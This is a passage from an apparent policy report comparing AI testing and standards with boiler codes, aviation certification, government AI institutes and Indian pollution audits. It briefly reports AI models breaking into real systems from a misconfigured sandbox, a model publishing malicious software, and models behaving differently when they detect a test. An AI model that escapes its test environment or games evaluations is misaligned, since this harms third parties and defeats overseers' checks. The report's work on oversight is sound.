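where *TS* is the strength of the steel, *t* the thickness of the plate, *E* the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the solid plate's, *R* the inside radius and *FS* a safety factor, set at 5 for new boilers. Take half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a seam 80% as strong as the plate, and a radius of 30 inches. That boiler could run at about 147 pounds per square inch, a fifth of the pressure at which it should burst.

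ASME could not force anyone to follow the code, but most US states and Canadian provinces eventually wrote it into law. Some boiler users and makers resisted. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes railroad managers who wanted separate inspection rules, and a Philadelphia engineer, John C. Parker, who in 1914 accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

Boiler explosions became rare over the twentieth century even though working pressures rose. ASME says the code contributed significantly to public safety. This is plausible because the code turned knowledge about plates and seams into rules that any state could enforce. But the same decades also brought better steel, welded seams, and electric motors that let many factories give up steam engines. To separate these causes, historians would have to compare states that adopted the code early with those that adopted it late. The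 evidence for the 1852 law is stronger.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers also paid for the best-known American tester of electrical goods, Underwriters Laboratories (UL). William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, where insurers feared fires. The next year he opened a small laboratory with insurers' money, and it became UL in 1901. UL tested products such as wires, fuses and fire doors, and let makers put its label on those that passed.

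State law made the boiler code compulsory, but UL's label spread mostly because customers wanted it. Insurers preferred buildings with approved equipment, shops were wary of selling goods without the label, and city inspectors looked for it. Government requirements for tested equipment came later and strengthened the practice.

UL had advantages that an AI tester lacks. Electrical fires were common enough for insurers to learn which products caused them, and engineers could reproduce the fault in a laboratory by overloading a wire until it overheated. Those at risk were also often the buyers or their insurers. A company that buys an AI coding agent has much less reason to pay for tests that protect third parties such as Hugging Face, so private demand alone is unlikely to produce enough testing of the most serious AI risks.

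### Harmonised standards in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes standards central to compliance while leaving their use voluntary. Its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, suitable training data, activity logs, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. "Appropriate" is too vague for a company to test its software against, so the Commission asks European standards bodies to write the technical detail. Once the Commission lists such a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching requirement. A company may use another method, but must then show that it meets the requirement.

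Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the law's requirements. For most uses on the Act's list, such as sorting job applications, the provider does the assessment itself and signs a declaration. A maker of face-recognition software can assess its own product only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission rules; otherwise it needs an outside certifier, called a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products.

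The standards are badly late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

The job was hard because the request covered ten subjects and the committees work by consensus among experts whose employers mostly pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) adds that standard-setters had never before had to turn fundamental rights and fairness into technical requirements. Engineers don't agree on how to measure fairness in a hiring tool, for example, because several reasonable definitions conflict.

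The EU postponed the rules. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says that late standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

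The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Commission wanted the rules to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards were ready, subject to final deadlines. Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. Fixed dates are better for the public because companies on the standards committees can't postpone the law by working slowly. But the EU could reach December 2027 with standards still missing. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a law professor who considers the Act's demands excessive, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only bought time.

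One standard, EN 18286, is finished, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. The standard describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures by which a company controls, documents and maintains its AI systems. It helps a company meet one article of the Act, but it does not set accuracy requirements for products such as hiring tools or tumour detectors. In October, the European Parliamentary Research Service listed the other standards as still under development.

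### The code of practice for general-purpose models

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security for the most capable models.

Developers that sign the safety chapter write a framework for managing severe risks and assess each model against it before release. They must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; major cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each danger, they define levels of risk and say which they will accept. They then add safeguards until the model's risk is at an acceptable level, and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The code also requires outside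 evaluators, with exceptions such as when the developer can show that the model is similar to one already found safe.

These commitments are more specific than most process standards. But each developer proposes its own acceptable level of risk, so two companies could both follow the code and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give developers that follow it a presumption of compliance with the Act.

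### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Two other process standards are in wide use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It sorts the work into four functions: *govern* (making people responsible for risks), *map* (working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm), *measure*, and *manage*. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements on similar topics for a company's management system, and an outside auditor can certify that the company meets them.

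A company could satisfy both and still release a dangerous model. Suppose a developer tests a model and finds that it can break into hospital networks. The team records the result, adds a filter that stops most attempts, and schedules a review in three months. A senior manager accepts the remaining risk in writing. An auditor could then find every procedure in order, even though the model is already on sale and some attempts still get past the filter.

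Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, more than a year before its models began breaking into real systems from a misconfigured test environment. The certificate covered how the company manages AI, so even if accurate, it gave no assurance that a particular test computer was cut off from the internet.

Good procedures still help. Anthropic could find the six bad runs among 141,006 only because it had kept the records, and a process standard can require record-keeping. But a regulator or court would be mistaken to treat a certificate of compliance with such a standard as evidence that a model is safe.

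### Why performance thresholds for AI are hard to write

A braking standard works because stopping distance means the same thing on every test track and directly affects the risk of a crash. AI testers have few measurements like that. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts to break into a test network, and a law bans models that succeed more than 20% of the time. The model passes if testers give it one attempt but fails if they give it ten independent attempts, because it then has a 65% chance of getting in at least once. The result also depends on which software tools the testers provide and how much computing time they allow. A usable threshold would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the computing time, and a real attacker might have more of each than the test allowed.

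Proving that a failure is rare takes many tests. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After 3,000 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The runs that Anthropic reviewed went wrong about once in 23,500. A model with that failure rate would have an 88% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, and testers would need about 70,000 clean runs to rule the rate out with the same confidence. Even this calculation overstates what clean runs can prove, because real failures cluster in unusual conditions that a test may never reproduce, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

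Tests also become obsolete quickly. In November 2023 researchers published GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%. Within ten months OpenAI's o1 outscored experts with doctorates on the hardest part of the set, and by the summer of 2025 the best models scored almost 90% on it. When nearly every new model gets close to full marks, a test can no longer distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. A statutory threshold based on such a test would become useless before most legislatures could amend it.

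The hardest problem is that a standard can set a threshold only for a failure that someone has already named. A boiler can fail in a limited number of ways, and engineers had seen most of them by 1915. But nobody writing a standard for AI systems would have thought to prohibit the steps that led Mythos 5 to publish malicious software.

Design standards for a model's surroundings avoid part of this problem, because they limit the damage without requiring regulators to predict the failure. A standard could require that test computers have no route to the internet, and that staff confirm this before each batch of runs by trying to connect. An inspector could check that in minutes, much as a steamboat inspector could check for a locked safety valve. Such a check would probably have exposed Anthropic's misconfiguration. Similar rules could cover storing model weights and logging what agents do.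 Regulators could write these now, without waiting for better tests.

### Revising a standard, and who gets to write it

ASME publishes a new edition of its boiler code every two years. Between editions, its committees issue "code cases", short rulings that allow a new material or method immediately. Several generations of AI models can appear in two years, so an AI standard needs to be updated faster than that. The legislature could set the goal, such as preventing a model from helping with major cyberattacks, and let an agency change the tests and thresholds by notice. Each threshold could also expire after a year unless the agency renewed it, which would force someone to check whether the test still worked.

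The European procedure has more steps. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the finished standard was adopted on July 12, 2026, and took legal effect on October 14, so official recognition alone took three months. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that overdue drafts could skip the final vote if they had passed an earlier one. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards do not arrive.

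Faster procedures give outsiders less time to object, while large companies have staff ready to respond. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the European committee writing the AI standards and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies. Kroet (2025) adds in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that almost a quarter of those represented US companies. This membership does not prove that companies got the standards they wanted, but outsiders can't easily check because the committee's minutes are not public.

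A non-governmental organisation complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In November 2026, she found no maladministration by the Commission. She still asked it to be more open, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Companies that help write a standard can use it against their competitors, as happened with the boiler code. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the US market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and a small rival, Hydrolevel, had begun to win customers. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues arranged for the company to send ASME a question about devices like Hydrolevel's. The subcommittee's chairman, an executive at Hartford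 Steam Boiler, drafted a reply suggesting that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held ASME itself liable under antitrust law.

The committees should include companies, because their engineers know things nobody else does, and a standard written without them could have as little substance as the inspection law of 1838. Committees can publish their minutes and their members' employers, and stop members from ruling on a competitor's product. Governments can also pay independent experts to take part, since few universities or charities can afford to send someone to years of meetings.

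## Choosing who tests: the maker, the state or a private firm

Once a standard exists, someone has to check products against it. Suppose a developer needs to know whether its new model could break into a hospital's network. Its own engineers can start testing before training ends, and can test a version without the filters used for customers. A government team may have information about how foreign intelligence services attack hospitals that the developer isn't allowed to see. A private security firm may employ specialists whom neither can hire, but it sees only what its contract allows, and it probably wants another contract next year, which could make it reluctant to report problems.

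| | Maker | State | Private firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the product best | Knows secret threats, but can't match industry pay | Has seen several makers' products |
| Access | Complete | Depends on the law or the maker's consent | Depends on the contract |
| Speed | Can test throughout development | Often starts late | Can start quickly, but must learn the product |
| Secrecy | Protects trade secrets, and can hide bad results | Can use classified information, but may not publish | Must keep its client's secrets |
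| Cost | Maker pays | Taxpayers or fee-payers pay | Usually the maker pays |
| Conflict of interest | Wants to sell the product | May want national companies to win | Wants repeat business |

An outside tester adds little if it shares the maker's assumptions. Irregular, a separate company from Anthropic, also failed to notice that the test computers could reach the internet.

Aviation regulators have tried to combine the maker's knowledge with the state's authority. They appoint the maker's own employees to act for the state.

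### How aircraft makers approve their own designs

Before a new airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that its design meets federal safety rules. That involves thousands of smaller findings, such as whether a wing can bear a certain load or whether a bundle of wires could catch fire. Federal law has long let the FAA delegate such findings to qualified private people. Since 2009 the large manufacturers have worked under an *Organization Designation Authorization*. The company sets up a unit of its own employees, who stay on its payroll, and the FAA authorises that unit to make findings on its behalf. The FAA chooses which findings to delegate and supervises the unit.

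The FAA delegates because it has neither the people nor all the knowledge to do the work itself. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing everything in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Defenders of delegation could also point out that large US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident, though better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control contributed to that too.

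At Boeing, about 1,500 employees worked in the delegated unit. The FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft from the 1960s, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) recounts. Boeing therefore applied to amend an existing certificate, and the FAA focused on what had changed. Boeing wanted the changes to look small, because airlines save money when pilots can switch to a new model without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training.

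The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which tended to make the nose rise too far in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS acted only when one sensor measured a steep angle to the oncoming air and another measured unusually high forces on the aircraft. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

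In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. The software could now move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and it no longer needed a high g-force reading to activate. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally.

Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as an addition to an existing system that would rarely operate. Some FAA test pilots learned of the 2016 change, but key FAA engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the system. Prosecutors charged only one of them,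 and a jury acquitted him.

The FAA had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing's unit, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. That assessment relied on pilots recognising and correcting a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) describes what followed. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. FAA analysts then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Less than five months after the first crash, an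 Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS.

After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). They also found that some people inside Boeing had raised concerns about MCAS and that the company had dismissed those concerns or dealt with them inadequately (AirInsight, 2020). In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

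The FAA kept the decision about pilot training for itself and still got it wrong because it relied on what Boeing told it, so delegation was not the only problem. An agency that does its own reviews needs a reliable way to learn about late changes to the product.

### The 2020 certification law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's unit individually, and managers who interfere with those members face civil penalties. The agency may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilot.

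The law also required a panel of experts to review how companies ran their units. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which made retaliation less likely, but that managers could still punish the unit's members through decisions about pay and furloughs. So the law seems to have reduced the conflict of interest without removing it, and probably no law could remove it while the company employs the person who makes the finding.

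### Delegated testing for AI

AI developers already test their own models, but their evaluators have no official role like that of Boeing's unit members. An AI agency could create one by approving particular engineers at each developer, requiring them to report dangerous results directly to the agency, and punishing managers who pressure them.

But the agency should delegate less than the FAA does. Engineers have agreed methods for testing a wing, and decades of accidents have shown them which assumptions fail. The methods for testing whether a model can attack a computer network are new and still contested. Under the 2020 law, an unfamiliar design is a reason for the regulator to examine the maker's assumptions before it delegates a judgement. By the same reasoning, an AI agency should run the tests for the most severe dangers itself. It could leave tests of ordinary accuracy to the developer,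 and use private specialists where it lacks staff, as long as the agency chooses and pays them.

The agency would also need to know about changes made after a model is submitted. A developer might send a model for testing in March and connect it in April to tools that let it control a computer, much as Boeing made MCAS stronger after first describing it. The SAFE AI Act proposes having government evaluators work inside the company, where it would be harder to keep such changes from them.

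### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best-resourced public tester of AI models. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it in 2025, and runs it as a research directorate inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, advises ministers and allied governments, and studies how to make AI systems safer. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

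No statute gives the institute the right to see a model or the power to stop one, so it can test only when companies agree. They have some reason to agree, because the institute finds flaws they would like to fix and cooperation may persuade politicians that compulsory testing is unnecessary. But a company can withdraw its consent when testing matters most.

The institute can test models with published weights without anyone's consent. It compared leading open and closed models on cyber tests and found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A regulator can use this gap to estimate how long restricting a closed model might keep the same ability from attackers.

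The institute competes for staff with the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer used to lead a governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have also held posts in the industry or at Oxford. People with this experience understand frontier models, but they may later want to return to their old jobs. A regulator can require waiting periods before staff move to a company they have tested, but this makes recruitment harder.

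The government also has its own interests. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. The same package included a separate biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Accepting such help may make the government reluctant to publish a damning test of the donors' products. Nothing in the announcement suggests that this has happened, but publishing results on a fixed schedule would make such reluctance easier to spot.

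### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it more towards national security and foreign competitors. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence", but the name CAISI remains more familiar.

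CAISI belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that wrote the AI Risk Management Framework. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign models for security flaws and hidden influence. Like the British institute, it can't compel access or block a release.

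One of its other duties is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This conflicts with testing, because a body that defends an industry abroad has a reason to play down the industry's faults. The FAA had a similar double role until 1996, when Congress removed promoting aviation from its legal mission after a fatal airliner crash in Florida.

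OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the centre early access to their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their own agreements in May 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). CAISI therefore had fairly broad access by the time the White House tried to make government testing more formal.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

An executive order from President Joe Biden required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected partners because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The administration then decided that it did want early access to such models.

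The resulting White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed several agencies to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects secret government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

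The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to those trusted partners, which could come well before the public release. News reports often counted from the public release instead. The order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. It also expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) concluded that compulsory review would probably need an act of Congress, except where the government sets conditions for its own suppliers.

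An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after companies complained, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. Thirty days may be enough to run an existing set of tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result and none to repeat the tests if the developer changes the model on day 25.

The administration finished the detailed framework on August 3 but did not disclose the document, the test measures or the starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The administration had still not released the framework on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

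There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train a model to score well on published tests, and the tests might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. But officials could publish the procedure and the names of participating companies without disclosing any test questions.

Secrecy also makes it harder to detect favouritism. In *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute said the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military and surveillance uses, and a federal judge had blocked the label as retaliation.

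Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, argues that careful companies will join a voluntary scheme and careless ones will stay away without consequences. This has been less of a problem at the frontier than it sounds, because most of the leading American developers had already agreed to some government testing. But the scheme is seriously weak in dealing with smaller firms and developers in China. A company that does join can also release its model after a bad result, because the order sets no penalty for bad results.

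### Budgets and staff compared with mature regulators

CAISI is very small. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its annual funding at $11.0 million and the administration's request for the 2027 budget year at $28.0 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $11 million would pay for about 30 technical employees, with nothing left for computing.

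| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $11.0 million (2026) | Small teams | None over release |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 100+ technical | None over release |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $940 million (2024) | About 2,800 | Licenses reactors |
| FAA safety staff | About $1.7 billion (2024) | Over 7,000 | Certifies aircraft, inspects airlines |

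FAA staff oversee thousands of aircraft, repair shops and pilots, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an AI tester could be much smaller and still do its job well. But the FAA missed the change to MCAS even with thousands of staff, which is a reason to doubt that 30 people could keep up with several frontier developers at once.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, or $26 million for the bare minimum. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre costing $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.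 These figures all come from people who want a bigger CAISI, but they are close enough to suggest that current funding is too low by a factor of about eight.

### Taxes or fees

Taxpayers fund both AI institutes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, partly by charging them a little over $300 for each hour its staff spend on their applications. Fees grow with the workload, so a regulator that receives twice as many applications can hire more reviewers without waiting for the legislature to respond. Fees also make the companies that create the risk pay for its regulation.

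If six AI developers shared the $84 million equally, each would pay $14 million. That would hardly matter to a company that spends billions on computing, but it would be 2.8% of revenue for one that earned $500 million. Charging developers in proportion to their revenue or computing power would be fairer.

Critics say the FDA's fees make it dependent on industry. To avoid this, the legislature could set a compulsory levy that goes to the tester whatever it finds. Voluntary testing can't easily work this way, because a company that objects to the fee can leave.

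### Surviving a change of government

A tester also has to outlast the politicians who created it. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 for independent advice on science and technology. In 1995 a new Republican majority, looking for budget cuts, stopped funding the office. Congress never repealed the law that established it, but that legal mandate couldn't keep the office open without money.

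CAISI has survived, but its work has changed greatly. According to reports by June 2026, officials had told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre keep publishing where possible, because outside researchers build on its results (Senator Budd's office, 2026). After those reports, the centre still published an assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on NIST's website.

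ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had gained and lost a director within days in April, and that the next one resigned after a few months. By November it had no permanent head, and former officials said its staff had begun reporting informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. An administration source gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason.

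Supporters of the move think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. They may be right, but the president also wants American companies to beat China's, and the centre's results could hinder that goal. A tester in that position needs protection from pressure to soften or withhold its results.

Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish quietly. The law could also require CAISI to publish a summary of every test within a fixed time, so that it could not legally stop reporting. Fees would protect its income. These protections would still be incomplete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own statute, fee income and commissioners with fixed terms, yet Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025. Britain's institute is no safer in law, since it is part of a ministry that a future government could reorganise at will.

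### Recognising another country's tests

A developer that sells worldwide won't want to repeat a month of tests in twenty countries, and most countries couldn't run them. Aviation has dealt with this problem since the Chicago Convention of 1944, under which countries accept each other's airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them meet international minimum standards. For a new design, the maker's home regulator does the full certification. Other regulators then *validate* the design by examining unusual features and points where their own rules differ, and accept the rest. An agreement between the United States and the European Union, in force since 2011, also lets each side check how well the other's system works.

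However, recognition can also spread a mistake. European regulators relied heavily on the FAA's work when they accepted the MAX in 2017. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX almost immediately and Europe soon followed, while the FAA waited three days. Foreign regulators then wanted to check more for themselves. In September 2020, authorities and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU met in London to review Boeing's proposed pilot training, Good Morning America reported. Europe let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did, and only after its own review.

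Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists members from ten countries and the EU. The network lets testers compare methods, but it doesn't require anyone to accept another member's results.

Some members can't get access to the model. PPC Land reports that the European Commission sought access to Mythos in spring 2026, and Anthropic told it that this required the US government's permission. The two sides reached an agreement by June 1, two months before the Commission gained its full enforcement powers under the AI Act. Those powers let it demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, but using them against an American company could start a trade dispute.

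Countries could share measurements more easily than decisions. Suppose British testers report that a model broke into a test network in three of ten attempts, and state the model version, the tools and the computing time. Canada could accept that result and still set a stricter limit on release. It would want the complete logs and the right to repeat some of the attempts, as a validating aviation regulator can ask for the home regulator's evidence. The developer would have to confirm that Canadians were getting the same version, with the same tools. Foreign regulators would find it much harder to accept results from the NSA's classified test, because most of them could not see how the NSA had obtained them.

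## Keeping auditors independent and competent

A private auditor usually depends for its income on the company it audits, which chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Canadian regulators who read a British government test result can at least assume that the testers did not depend on the developer for their income.

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from one AI developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. Its engineers then find that an important safeguard doesn't work. If the firm would lose the contract by reporting this honestly, an honest report would cost it $5 million. A lenient report could cost $20 million in fines and lost business, but only if someone discovers it. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost of a lenient report is $2 million, which is less than the cost of an honest one. Honesty is the better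 business decision only when the chance of discovery is above 25%.

Many auditors would write a harsh report even at the risk of losing the client. But clients can then move to a more lenient competitor, and over the years the lenient firms get more of the work. A regulator can stop clients from choosing their own auditors, so that a firm no longer risks its contract by writing a harsh report. The regulator can also check auditors' work more often, which makes it more likely to discover lenient reports. Researchers in India tried both measures together.

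### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports the readings to the state's pollution board. The factory hires and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that looked strict on paper. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

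Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the existing one. In the reformed system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee in the first year was a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found. Staff from independent engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.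 In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. Auditors at those plants had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The reform cut that rate by about 80%.

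The readings for airborne particles show how the auditors cheated. In the old system, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading passes without attracting attention. When the colleges measured the same plants, 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Some false reporting continued under the reform, when auditors reported 39% of plants in that range and the colleges found 14% there.

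Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system. This makes it unlikely that the reform worked only by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The board's penalties probably explain this, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

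The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. The size of the fall in pollution is less certain, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges' staff might collude with the auditors. Gujarat's board adopted random assignment in 2015.

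### Which of these conditions could hold for AI

Central payment would be easy to copy, for example through the kind of compulsory levy that could fund a government tester.

Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to take the same measurements. A lottery among three or four AI auditors could give a biological weapons question to a cybersecurity firm, or pick a firm that had advised the developer the year before. An auditor who moved to a rival developer would also carry valuable secrets. It can take months to learn how a developer trains and tests its models, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A regulator could instead choose from a short list of qualified firms, since the main aim is to keep developers from choosing their own auditors.

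Surprise re-checks work only if someone else can reproduce the original result. A second team could repeat a test of whether a model can break into a network, as long as the developer kept the exact version of the model and the auditor kept the logs. But two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether a developer takes its security team's warnings seriously enough. An accuracy bonus would therefore suit only the measurable parts of an audit.

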